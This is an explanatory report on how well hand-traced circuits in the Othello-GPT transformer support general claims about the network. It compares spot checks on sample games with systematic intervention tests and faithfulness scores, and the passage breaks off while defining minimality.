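# Checking a hand-identified circuit against its general claim: spot checks on sample games and systematic tests

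## Othello-GPT, circuits and what a general claim says

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast it with behavioural testing, which records only the network's inputs and outputs. Researchers often start with one input, trace the computation back through the network to the parts that seem responsible for a result, and check whether those parts behave the same way on some other inputs. They then describe what they found as something the network does in general.

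A circuit is the set of parts and connections that researchers single out in a model. A general claim is the statement that the circuit works as described for every input in some range. In a spot check, a researcher looks over a few more inputs by eye. In a systematic test, the researcher uses a stated range of inputs, a fixed measure and a fixed pass mark, and tests every case or a proper sample of them. How much a spot check supports a general claim depends a good deal on what the claim is taken to mean.

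Othello-GPT is a small transformer (the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude) that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. It is convenient for testing general claims about circuits because researchers can always compute the right answer from the game's exact rules. In 2024, researchers traced two circuits in it by hand, starting from a single game.

### The game

In Othello, two players, Black and White, share a board of 64 cells. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four central cells, and Black moves first. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a legal move places a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The mover then flips all the discs trapped this way, in every direction. Players must pass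 when they have no legal move, and may not pass otherwise. The game ends when neither player can move, which can happen before the board is full, and the player with more discs wins.

The diagram shows the middle of the board over the first two moves, with B for black, W for white and a dot for blank.

```
     Start           Black plays C3     White plays C2

    2 3 4 5             2 3 4 5            2 3 4 5
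C   . . . .         C   . B . .        C   W B . .
D   . W B .         D   . B B .        D   . W B .
E   . B W .         E   . B W .        E   . B W .
F   . . . .         F   . . . .        F   . . . .
```

This report follows the 2024 work on Othello-GPT in using letters for rows and numbers from 0 to 7 for columns, so B4 is directly below A4. The federation uses letters for columns and numbers the rows from 1. Suppose Black plays C3, trapping the white disc on D3 against the black disc on E3. D3 turns black. White then plays C2, which traps D3 diagonally against the white disc on E4, and D3 turns white again.

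D3 changed colour twice in two moves but never became blank, because a disc stays where it is once placed. Whether a cell is blank therefore depends only on whether anyone has played there, while its colour depends on the order of the moves that followed. If the network has a simple mechanism for computing any property of the board, blankness is a good candidate.

### The network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games made of legal but otherwise random moves. The network receives only the list of moves, without the board, the colours or the rule about flipping. Each unit of input, or token, stands for one of the 60 playable cells, and the four central cells need no token. After each move, the network gives a probability to each possible next move.

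On games outside the training data, Othello-GPT's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training. Memorizing particular games does not explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with one particular opening move, which removes a quarter of the game tree. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

The network has about 25 million parameters, arranged in 8 layers. Each layer holds 8 attention heads and an MLP, a block of 2,048 neurons. What connects them is the residual stream, a running list of 512 numbers that the network keeps at each position in the move sequence. The list begins as an embedding, a learned set of numbers for the move at that position and for the position itself. Every component then adds its output to the list. Barez and colleagues write the stream after layer ℓ as

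h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ),

where h_0 is the embedding and each bracket holds what one layer's attention heads and neurons added.

Attention heads carry information between positions. At move index 30 (counting from 0), a head assigns a weight to each move index from 0 to 30, reads from the stream at each one, and adds the weighted sum to the stream at 30. It can't read from later moves. A neuron works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream's 512 numbers at that position by its input weights, sums the results, and passes the total through a function that roughly keeps positive values and discards negative ones. It then adds a fixed output direction to the stream, scaled by the function's output. So if a player fills B3 at move index 29, the network can register this at move index 30 only if an attention head carries the information there.

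Researchers also number layers, heads and neurons from 0, so head 0.2 is head 2 of layer 0, and L1N421 is neuron 421 of layer 1.

### Reading the board from the inside

A linear probe is a direction in the 512-dimensional space used to detect one property, such as "B3 is blank". Researchers find it by training a simple classifier on many residual streams for which they know whether the property holds. Projecting a new stream onto this direction gives a score for the property.

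Li and colleagues trained linear probes to classify each cell as black, white or blank, and the probes got at least 20% of cells wrong at every layer. A more flexible, nonlinear probe reduced the error to 1.7%. They concluded that the network had no simple linear representation of the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels, from black and white to "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move. Linear probe accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6% at the best layer.

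The relabelling works because Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides. Nanda explains in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that Black's legal moves become White's if every disc on the board changes colour, so one set of calculations can work for both players. In the diagram, D3 is black after Black's first move. White is about to play, so D3 counts as "yours". If the disc had stayed black through White's turn, it would have counted as "mine" at the next position. A probe for "black" therefore has to detect something whose sign reverses with every move. This doesn't happen with blank cells, which are blank for both players.

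Nanda computed the blank direction for each cell by subtracting half the trained black direction and half the trained white direction from the trained blank direction. Nearly all of the hand-traced account of blank cells depends on projections onto directions computed this way.

An accurate probe shows that the information is in the stream, but not that the network uses it. Nanda warns that a probe can pick up a side effect of some other computation. Nanda and colleagues therefore edited the stream. In 1,000 test positions they pushed it along a probe direction, for example to change a disc from "yours" to "mine", and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors was 2.72 without the edit and 0.10 with it, so later layers evidently depend on these directions. The edits do not identify which components write to these directions, which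 is a question about circuits.

### Circuits and the tools for testing them

A transformer's computation forms a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of that graph whose components jointly contribute to a particular computation or behaviour. They distinguish two lines of circuit research. Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces a capability over a whole dataset, while others trace how the network reached its output on one input. A circuit found in a single Othello game is at first an account of one input, and the general claim is that it also accounts for a capability.

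The tool that takes the least effort is direct contribution, which measures how much each component adds to the residual stream's projection onto a probe direction. The residual stream is a sum, so its projection is also a sum, with one term per component (setting aside a rescaling step that transformers apply between layers). The 2024 research note *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* reports, for instance, that neuron L0N1442 contributes strongly against "B3 is blank" on the move that fills B3. This is an observation, made without changing anything in the network.

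In ablation, the researcher replaces a component's output with zero, with its average, or with its value on another input, and measures the effect. One could set L0N1442 to zero at the move that fills B3 and see whether the network starts to treat B3 as blank. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) ablated neurons that seemed to detect one particular pattern that makes a move legal. The probability of the move fell by 0.057 on average when that pattern made it legal, and by 0.031 when a different pattern did.

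Patching copies a component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another. For example, one game might include a move at A4, while a second game is identical except for a different legal move in its place. If copying one attention head's output from the first run into the second makes the network treat A4 as occupied, that head carries the information. Nanda and colleagues built a set of 4,569 partial games like these, but they used it to compare the heads' outputs between the two versions and did no patching.

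### Every game, every cell, every move

The sentence "the model uses this circuit to tell that a cell is not blank" could describe one moment in one game. As a finding about the network, it means that for every game g in some set G, every cell c of the 60 playable cells, and every move index t from the move that fills c to the end of the sequence, this circuit makes the residual stream at t represent c as not blank.

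The network reads the first 59 moves of a 60-move game. One playable cell is occupied at move index 0, two at move index 1, and so on, up to 59 at move index 58. One game therefore contains 1,770 cases, each a pair of an occupied cell and a move index. If a player fills B3 at move index 29, B3 accounts for 30 of these cases.

The set G needs stating too. Li and colleagues had about 140,000 championship games as well as their random ones, and experts tend to reach different positions from a random player, so a circuit could work throughout one collection and fail in part of the other. "Every" may also be meant strictly or as shorthand for "nearly always", and a single exception refutes the strict version but barely weakens the loose one. The range of games can change even within one document. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, the companion to the note on blank cells, states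 a rule that holds "across all games" and later describes a neuron that appears to follow it "across all focus games", meaning the 50 games its author could look at.

### Four claims in one verb

The word "uses" is at least as ambiguous as the word "cell". It can mean that the pattern is present, has a causal effect, is sufficient, or is the only one the network uses.

Observation can test presence, the claim that the named components make the described contributions whenever a cell is occupied. Nanda and colleagues came close to checking part of this claim for the whole board. They passed the embedding of each move through the read and write weights of the first-layer attention heads and compared the result with the blank direction for that cell. The average cosine similarity over all 60 cells was −0.862, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. Because the calculation uses only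 weights, the choice of games cannot bias it. But it leaves out how much attention a head gives to the relevant earlier move in an actual game, and it cannot show what would happen if the contributions were missing.

A circuit has a causal effect if changing it changes the result. Establishing this requires an ablation or a patch. Sufficiency is a stronger condition, under which the network should still register the cell as not blank when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Faithfulness scores measure how nearly this holds. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use a weaker sense of "sufficient". They apply it to a set of components when intervening on that set is enough to shift the output, which is closer to what "causal effect" means here.

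Exclusive use means that no other route leads to the same result. Joshi and colleagues stress that patching cannot establish this, because other pathways may do the job equally well. This is a practical concern for Othello-GPT because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. Nanda saw signs of this redundancy when he patched an internal component and the last MLP layer seemed to adjust its output to compensate. Singh and colleagues likewise took the incomplete effect of their ablations as a sign of mechanisms they had missed.

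Redundancy also means that the four claims don't form a simple order from weak to strong. If two circuits can each mark B3 as occupied on their own, ablating either one may change almost nothing, because the other remains. Both circuits are present and sufficient, but neither is exclusive, and a researcher who only ablated them one at a time could conclude that neither matters.

It is often unclear which claim a published paper is making. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They blame unsettled vocabulary more than unreliable results. That seems fair, since their method maps verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" onto levels of causal evidence, and authors may use those verbs loosely. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions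 for Causal Claims*, found that none of the 10 papers in their first audit had a section stating what must be true for its measurements to support its causal conclusions. An audit of 30 papers with two human coders pointed the same way, although the exact counts depended on the coding rules. These studies don't show that the circuits in question are wrong, but they suggest that a reader cannot recover the claim from the wording alone.

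A single good example makes the ambiguity easy to miss. At move index 29 of the game in which the 2024 tracing began, a player fills B3. The score for "B3 is blank" drops, and one of the layer's 2,048 neurons contributes strongly to the drop. The neuron looks like the cause because its contribution coincides with the move. It also seems sufficient to produce the drop because the contribution is large, and it looks like the only neuron responsible because no other contributes much.

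But the plot involves no intervention, so even within this game the causal reading is an inference. Showing sufficiency would require silencing the rest of the network. A backup that acts only when the main route fails would not show up in the plot. If ablating the neuron made the network lose track of B3, that would settle the causal question, but only for one of that game's 1,770 pairs.

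## The case for tracing a few games by hand

The researcher who plotted L0N1442's contribution first wanted to find out what sort of mechanism the network might have, not to settle all 1,770 pairs. That meant picking one cell, tracing the computation back until it made sense, and then looking elsewhere for cases that didn't fit. Defenders of this approach argue that someone has to formulate a general claim before anyone can test it, and that reading a few cases closely is the quickest way to formulate one. They don't usually hold that a few games prove the claim.

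The two 2024 notes on Othello-GPT are a good example. The same researcher wrote both and shows each step of the work, including a first hypothesis that turned out to be too simple.

### Following B3 through game 0

*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* starts its trace by projecting the residual stream after each layer onto the "B3 is blank" direction. The researcher looked for the earliest layer where the score is high until a player fills B3 and low afterwards. Most of this difference is already present after layer 0, and later layers make it clearer.

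The researcher then plotted how much the embedding, the attention heads and the neurons each contributed to the layer-0 score at every move. The heads' output distinguished a blank B3 from a filled one well, except at move index 29, when the player filled the cell. The researcher couldn't tell from the B3 plot whether the drop at that move came from the embedding, the neurons or both.

So the researcher looked at B5, which a player fills at move index 10 of the same game. In this case the neurons, not the embedding, accounted for most of the drop. This one extra example was enough to distinguish between two explanations that B3 had left open. It also suggested that neurons register a move as it happens and heads carry the information to later positions.

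The researcher split the neurons' output into 2,048 separate contributions and found that one neuron, L0N1442, contributed strongly at move index 29, when a player filled B3, and at no other point in the game. In a second game it contributed at a different index, again when a player filled B3. The researcher then checked all 50 focus games using OthelloScope, a website with a page for each of the network's neurons, and found that L0N1442 fires exactly when a player has just filled B3. L0N1198 does the same for B5.

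Two such neurons suggest that there may be one for every playable cell. For each move in game 0, the researcher took the neuron with the most negative contribution to the "blank" direction of the cell just filled. The neuron counted as a move detector if this contribution was more than 100 times the average size of a layer-0 neuron's contribution and if it contributed little to that direction at every other move. Exactly one neuron per cell met both conditions. The researcher then saw in plots for 20 games that the same neurons responded to the same cells, whatever order the cells were filled in.

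This search has a measure and a partly numerical pass mark, so it is the closest thing in the note to a systematic test. But the pass mark is less strict than it seems. The layer has 2,048 neurons, so a neuron that contributes 100 times the average may account for only 5% of the total size of their contributions. Also, because the network reads at most 59 moves of a game, game 0 can supply detectors for at most 59 of the 60 playable cells.

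The researcher next traced what makes the detectors fire. L0N1442's input comes almost entirely from the part of the embedding that encodes the move rather than its place in the sequence, and the attention heads add very little. The researcher saw this for every move of game 0 and in an unspecified number of other games. This makes sense for a neuron that detects when B3 is filled, since the B3 token appears only at that move.

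If the embedding already identifies the move, it could point along the "not blank" direction without a neuron. The researcher couldn't explain what the network gains from using one, but guessed that the network might store the information redundantly because it has spare capacity.

### Carrying the information forward

To find which head moves information about B3 to move index 30, the researcher split the attention output into its eight heads and checked at every move which one contributed most against "blank" for the cell filled one move earlier. Head 0.2 contributed most, both in game 0 and in 20 other games inspected by eye.

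A head's contribution can be broken down further, by the earlier positions it reads from. For head 0.2 at move index 30,

contribution = Σₖ A(30, k) × s(k), for k = 0 to 30.

Here A(30, k) is the attention weight the head gives to move index k, and s(k) measures how strongly the information it reads there points in the "B3 is blank" direction after passing through the head's own weights. Nearly all of the sum comes from k = 29. The attention weights favour the previous move, and s(k) spikes at the move that fills B3.

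The attention weights need more checking than s(k). In layer 0 a head takes only embeddings as input, so s(k) depends mostly on the move at position k and the model's fixed weights, and should be much the same in any game. The attention weights depend on the rest of the sequence, so an unusual game could disrupt the mechanism by changing them.

Head 0.3 does the same for the cell filled two moves earlier. The researcher checked this on "several" games and reports that plots of the information flow look similar at other moves and in other games.

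For anything older, the researcher offers a conjecture based on two observations. First, s(k) spikes in all eight heads when a player fills the cell in question, so any of them could carry the information. Second, three heads together attend to every earlier move in game 0. Heads 0.0 and 0.7 attend to the moves one, three, five and so on back, and another head attends to the moves two, four, six and so on back.

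How strongly a head attends to each move is a separate question from which moves it can reach. A head's attention weights add up to one, so at the last position the network reads, a head that spreads them evenly over the 29 moves an even number of steps back gives each a weight of about 1/29. Measurement would show whether that is enough to mark all 29 cells as filled, but the researcher chose to "leave a check of the general case to future work".

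Most of the general claim depends on that check. Of the 1,770 pairs in a 60-move game, 59 involve a cell filled on the current move, 58 involve a cell filled one move earlier, and 57 involve a cell filled two moves earlier. These 174 pairs are a little under 10% of the total, and the other 1,596 rest on the conjecture.

The note is also inconsistent about which head the conjecture names. The head that attends to even-numbered steps back is 0.6 in the body but 0.5 in the summary. Head 0.6 seems more likely, because the researcher's companion note describes head 0.5 as having a fairly constant attention pattern, which doesn't sound like one that skips every other move. A reader who followed the summary and ablated head 0.5 could easily reject a correct account.

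### A rule for the column below A4

A cell's colour is harder to compute than whether it is blank. To study colour, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* starts with a change between layers for cell C4 at move index 5 of game 0. After layer 0, the probe gives about equal probability to "mine" and "theirs" (the note's word for "yours"). After layer 1, it correctly classifies the cell as "theirs".

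Layer 1's neurons were responsible for most of this. They contributed −0.77 along the "C4 is mine" direction, compared with +0.19 from the layer's heads and −0.07 from the incoming residual stream. A few neurons stood out, and the researcher followed L1N421. Its output weights point away from "mine" for B4, C4 and D4, so when it fires, it marks three neighbouring cells in one column as "theirs".

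Tracing L1N421's input back showed that the part from layer-0 neurons was dominated by L0N260, which the researcher already knew as the move detector for A4. The embedding also pushed L1N421 towards firing when a player filled A4. These findings led to the first version of the rule: if a player has just filled A4, mark the cells below it as theirs.

This makes sense as Othello strategy. A4 is on the top edge of the board, directly above B4, C4 and D4. Whoever plays there has to trap discs along the edge, down the column or along a diagonal. If they trap discs down the column, the discs just below A4 become their own, which makes those discs "theirs" to the player about to move.

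The researcher also worked out how much of the change in C4 this explains. L1N421 accounts for about 37% of the change, and the signal from A4, through the embedding and L0N260, accounts for about 60% of L1N421's activation. Multiplying the two gives 22%, which the researcher reports as 20 to 25%. Two more neurons, L1N1845 and L1N865, supply another 30% of the layer-1 neurons' contribution and also push several cells in the column towards "theirs". The layer-0 attention heads together were the largest single input to L1N421, with each contributing about equally, but the researcher did not try to interpret this input.

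So the rule accounts for less than a quarter of the change, even at the move where the researcher found it. The rule could still be real, but it would be one contributor among several, and the claim that the network "uses this circuit" to work out the colour of C4 would be far too strong.

### The 13 games that didn't fit

A player who fills A4 might trap discs only along the edge or a diagonal. B4 and C4 can then stay blank or belong to the player about to move, and the simple rule would give the wrong answer. The researcher looked for such exceptions rather than for more games where the rule worked. In 13 of the 50 focus games, B4 or C4 did not end up as "theirs".

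In six of them, one of the two cells was blank (B4 in games 3, 11, 15, 33 and 41, and C4 in game 36). In the other seven, at least one of the cells was "mine". The OthelloScope page for L1N421 showed that the neuron fires every time a player fills A4, except in the six games with a blank cell.

The simple rule was therefore wrong, and the pattern of its failures showed how to correct it. Under the revised rule, if a player has just filled A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is blank, the network marks B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. The rule needs no condition for D4 because it is one of the four central cells, which are never blank.

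The revised rule matches L1N421's behaviour in all 50 games, but the researcher used those same games to revise it, so the match shows only that the rule fits the data already seen. Testing whether the rule predicts L1N421's behaviour would require games that weren't used to revise it.

In the seven "mine" games, L1N421 fires and pushes the board representation the wrong way. The rule is therefore right about B4 and C4 in 37 of the 44 games where it applies (84%), and something later in the network has to correct the other seven. To track the correction, the researcher labelled a cell "mine" or "theirs" when the probe gave that label a probability above 0.8, and "confused" otherwise. In game 23, for example, both cells are "theirs" after layer 2, "confused" after layer 3 and "mine" after layer 4. Both cells are labelled correctly by layer 4 in all seven games.

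The researcher concludes that the network takes longer to settle when the rule misfires. The seven games support this unevenly. In game 47, C4 already reads as mine after layer 1, which contains L1N421. In games 26 and 39, a wrong reading appears after layer 0, before L1N421 can have any effect. The only reading the note gives for a game where the rule is right is that of C4 in game 0, which settles after layer 1. That leaves little to compare the delay with.

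### How a blank B4 stops the rule

To see what suppresses L1N421 when B4 is blank, the researcher compared its inputs in game 0 and game 11. In game 11, a player fills A4 at move index 28 while B4 is still blank.

| Source of L1N421's input | Game 0, move index 5 | Game 11, move index 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| Layer-0 heads | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| Layer-0 neurons | 1.12 | −0.58 |
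| Layer-1 heads | −0.08 | −0.31 |

The A4 detector L0N260 pushes L1N421 towards firing in both games, but in game 11 another layer-0 neuron, L0N377, pushes more strongly against firing. According to its OthelloScope page, L0N377 fires in exactly the five focus games where a player fills A4 before B4.

L0N377's activation depends on whether B4 was filled earlier, and only attention heads can carry that information to it. The researcher plotted each head's contribution to L0N377, at the move that fills A4, for all 50 games. The contributions of heads 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 separated the five games from the rest. The researcher then broke down head 0.4's contribution by earlier position and found a large negative signal from the move that fills B4 whenever that move comes before A4. The plots for heads 0.1 and 0.5 looked the same by eye.

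The mechanism works by a double negative. When a player fills A4, L0N377 fires by default and blocks L1N421. If B4 is already filled, the three heads send a negative signal that stops L0N377 from firing, so L1N421 can fire.

This account is probably incomplete. Between game 0 and game 11, the layer-0 neurons' contribution to L1N421 falls by 1.70, which the researcher traced to L0N377. But the layer-0 heads' direct contribution also falls, by 1.30, and the researcher doesn't explain why. Perhaps the heads also pass information about B4 directly to L1N421. Or the drop may have nothing to do with B4, since the two positions come from different games and are 23 moves apart.

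There is much less evidence for the condition on C4. Game 36 is the only focus game in which a player fills A4 while C4 is blank and B4 is not. L1N421 stays inactive there, as the revised rule requires, but its inactivity in a single game could have some other cause. The researcher supposes that a similar mechanism exists for C4 but did not try to find it.

### What the researcher checked, claim by claim

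The two notes contain at least a dozen separate claims, and the evidence for them ranges from one move to 50 games.

| Claim | What the researcher checked it on |
|---|---|
| L0N1442 fires only when a player has just filled B3 | Plots for two games, then 50 games on OthelloScope |
| Each playable cell has its own move detector | A search through game 0, then 20 games by eye |
| The embedding, not attention, makes the detectors fire | All moves of game 0, then an unstated number of other games |
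| Head 0.2 marks the cell filled one move ago | Game 0, then 20 games by eye |
| Head 0.3 marks the cell filled two moves ago | Game 0, then "several" games by eye |
| Other layer-0 heads mark cells filled earlier | Attention patterns in game 0; the full check left to future work |
| The A4 signal through L1N421 explains 20–25% of the change in C4 | One move of game 0 |
| L1N421 fires when a player fills A4, unless B4 or C4 is blank | 50 games by eye, the same ones that shaped the rule |
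| L0N377 fires when a player fills A4 before B4 | 50 games by eye, in five of which it fires |
| L0N377 is what holds L1N421 back | One comparison, between games 0 and 11 |
| Heads 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 tell L0N377 about B4 | Contributions plotted for all 50 games |
| A blank C4 also stops L1N421 | Game 36 only; mechanism not traced |
| Many similar rules together produce the whole board | Left to future work |

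The number of games is a poor guide to how well supported each claim is. The claim about L0N377 covers 50 games, but the neuron plays a role in only five of them. The claim about head 0.2 covers about 20 games, each of which tests it at dozens of moves.

Checking by eye also suits some claims better than others. As the researcher points out, anyone can read the conditions of the A4 rule off the list of moves, so a glance at OthelloScope shows whether L1N421 fits the rule. A neuron in a later layer might respond to a property that earlier layers computed, and the list of moves would then help much less.

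### Why researchers defend this kind of work

In *How I think about my research process* (2025), Nanda divides a project into four stages: choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses and distilling the results for readers. The goal of exploration is to gain information. He recommends running many quick experiments, plotting the data in different ways and regularly asking whether one is learning enough for the time spent. He thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they should have a clear hypothesis while they are still exploring.

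On this view, demanding a systematic test at the start is a mistake because there is nothing definite to test yet. Before looking at game 0, the researcher could ask only how the network computes whether a cell is mine. Afterwards, the researcher could ask a yes-or-no question about whether L1N421 stays inactive whenever a player fills A4 while B4 is blank.

Nanda's scheme also limits the defence of tracing games by hand. He expects researchers at the testing stage to look for alternative explanations, bugs and simple baselines that do just as well. When they write up the work, the evidence should persuade a sceptical outsider, which he considers harder than persuading oneself. A researcher can reasonably decide that an idea is worth pursuing after looking through 20 games by eye. This is weaker evidence for a reader who can't see which plots the researcher looked at or what would have counted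 as a failure.

A second argument is that close reading turns up hypotheses that no score would suggest. A faithfulness score can rank proposed circuits, but someone has to propose them first. Scoring the simple A4 rule would not have revealed that it fails when B4 is blank. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) expect that finding the hypothesis will often be harder than testing it, especially as models become more capable. They studied Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which show how interpretable features inside a model influence one another and the output on a single prompt.

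"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traces how a model completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The researchers expected the model to pick its rhyme when it reached the end of the second line. The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the second line began, which suggested that the model plans its rhyme in advance. To test this, they injected a planned word into a random sample of 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the model ended its line with that word. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated, and could not tell whether their tools had missed the others or the model doesn't always plan.

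Inspection can also widen a claim. While studying how a model computes 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They looked through other texts where the feature was active and found astronomical tables and academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal that counts its volumes from 1959, and the answer is 1995. Replacing the feature with one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998. Someone building an arithmetic test set would be unlikely to include journal citations without having seen this first.

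Tracing a few cases by hand can also be quick. Lindsey and colleagues report that when attribution graphs work, a trained person can identify the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and the overall picture within an hour or two, although validation may take longer. The Othello notes used even simpler methods, since the researcher mainly ran the network on 50 games and projected its activations onto known directions. This is a good reason to start with a few cases but a weaker reason to stop there, at least for Othello-GPT, because once someone has written down the A4 rule, a short program can check when L1N421 fires in thousands of games.

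Small claims are also easier to prove wrong. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) argues that it is very hard to say anything reliably true about a whole network, whereas someone who understands a small circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change. It compares this work with early microscopy, where the discovery of cells changed biology even though it was a qualitative result. It also supports stating bold claims early. Two of the three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839 survive in modern biology, while the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

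Their own main example shows how far the study of a small circuit can go. They identified neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that seemed to detect curves, and supported this with seven kinds of evidence. They generated images that made the neurons fire, looked at real photographs that did so, drew artificial curves and rotated the images. They worked out from the weights how the neurons detected curves, examined which later neurons used the result, and set the weights of a replacement by hand. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared such hand-built neurons with the originals and found that they responded similarly across a range of curve sizes and orientations.

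Rebuilding a circuit is a demanding check, because any gap in the explanation makes the rebuilt circuit behave differently from the original. Even so, Olah and colleagues did not rule out that curve neurons occasionally respond to something other than curves. The A4 rule would be manageable to rebuild, since it involves three named neurons and three heads. A hand-built version would soon show whether L0N377 alone can explain the effect of a blank B4.

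Defenders also point out that researchers who do good case work state its limits. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs", meaning that a mechanism operates in some contexts but may not operate in others. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published cases as a biased sample. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) include a study based on one attribution graph. In it, Claude has been told to be a preschool student and says it doesn't know the square root of 27. In the introduction, Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

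Such labels help readers judge how far to trust a result, but they don't show what a wider study would have found. In a 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 without showing how it computes x + y in general. Graphs of individual sums show features that work like entries in a lookup table. Researchers who studied many sums together found evidence, barely visible in the single-sum graphs, that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry.

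The same review describes observation as the first of two steps, followed by targeted experiments, and compares it to the cataloguing of finch beaks that preceded the theory of evolution. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues ran such experiments for the couplet and the journal citation, changing features inside the model and watching the output. The Othello notes contain only observations. The researcher never switched off L0N377 in game 11 to see whether L1N421 would then fire.

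## The case for intervention tests over a stated set of inputs

Switching off L0N377 in game 11 would show only what it does in that game. Some researchers want much more evidence before they accept a circuit as an account of what a network does in general. They think whoever proposes the circuit should state a set of inputs, replace everything outside the circuit on each one, and measure how much of the network's behaviour remains. They judge the claim by its score on that set, and without a score they consider it a hypothesis, however many plots are consistent with it.

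### What a plot of contributions leaves out

A neuron's direct contribution is the projection of its output v onto a probe direction d. A later neuron with input weights u receives u · v from the first neuron, and this value can be very different from d · v. In two dimensions, let v = (3, 4), d = (1, 0) and u = (4, −3). The direct contribution is d · v = 3, but the later neuron receives u · v = 4 × 3 − 3 × 4 = 0.

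Nanda and colleagues changed Othello-GPT's predicted moves by shifting the residual stream along the probe directions, so the later layers depend on those directions. But this intervention acted on the stream as a whole, so it doesn't show that removing L0N1442's contribution would change any prediction. Other components may supply enough without it, or a later layer may overwrite it.

A component can also matter a lot without contributing directly. L0N377 seems to affect the colour of C4 by silencing L1N421, so its output doesn't need to point along the "C4 is mine" direction. The 2024 researcher found L0N377 by tracing L1N421's inputs. A ranking of neurons by their direct contribution to C4 could have missed it.

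Plots also cannot rule out a backup that acts only when the main route fails. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites an example in language models that McGrath and colleagues described in 2023. When researchers ablate important attention heads, other heads increase their contributions and make up for the loss.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) offer a theoretical foundation for intervention tests. They treat an explanation as a simplified algorithm that should be faithful to the network's details. To test an explanation, a researcher can change a value in the algorithm, make the matching change inside the network, and check whether the two outputs change in the same way.

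### Faithfulness as a fraction

The circuit researchers have studied most in this way is in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes it. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The stated set of inputs consists of 15 sentence templates filled with different names. The paper ablates everything outside the circuit by replacing its activations with their averages over sentences that have the same form but three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", and so no single right answer.

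A common way to turn such a test into a number is the faithfulness score. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, write it as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)).

Here G is the full model, C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and ∅ is the model with the circuit ablated as well. The function m measures task performance. Rai and colleagues use the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer to a counterfactual prompt. A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

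Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a logit 4 higher than "John", so m(G) = 4. The counterfactual prompt swaps the two names. When all the activations come from that prompt, the model gives "John" a logit 4 higher than "Mary", so m(∅) = −4. If the circuit alone gives "Mary" a logit 2.4 higher, its faithfulness is (2.4 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.8. A circuit with a logit difference of 4.8 in favor of "Mary" scores 1.1, because it exceeds the full model's difference, and one with a difference of 4.8 in favor of "John" scores −0.1.

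Wang and colleagues used a simpler version with no baseline, m(C) / m(G), and reported 87% for their circuit. On that version, the example circuit would score 2.4 / 4, or 60%, rather than 80%. The difference matters because researchers who automate circuit search often add connections until the score reaches a target, typically at least 80%.

To score the A4 rule, a researcher could let m be the projection onto "C4 is mine" after layer 1 and measure it at every move that fills A4 in a few thousand games. Replacement activations could come from other games at the same move index. The 2024 researcher estimated that the signal from A4 through L1N421 explains 20 to 25% of the change in C4 at one move, so a circuit with only that route would probably fall far short of 80%.

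### Completeness and minimality

A circuit can be perfectly faithful and still leave out half of the mechanism. For example, suppose heads P and Q can each supply the whole answer, so that m is 4 if either is working and 0 if neither is. A researcher who has found only P keeps P, ablates everything else and gets the full model's score of 4.

Wang and colleagues introduced completeness to catch this. For every set K of components in the circuit, they required the gap

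|m(C∖K) − m(G∖K)|

to be small, where C∖K is the circuit with K also ablated and G∖K is the full model with only K ablated. In the example, ablating P leaves the circuit with a score of 0, while the full model still scores 4 because Q is intact. The gap of 4 shows that the circuit lacks something the model can fall back on.

They introduced minimality for the opposite mistake, which is to include parts that do nothing. For each component v in the circuit there should be some set K of the other components for which

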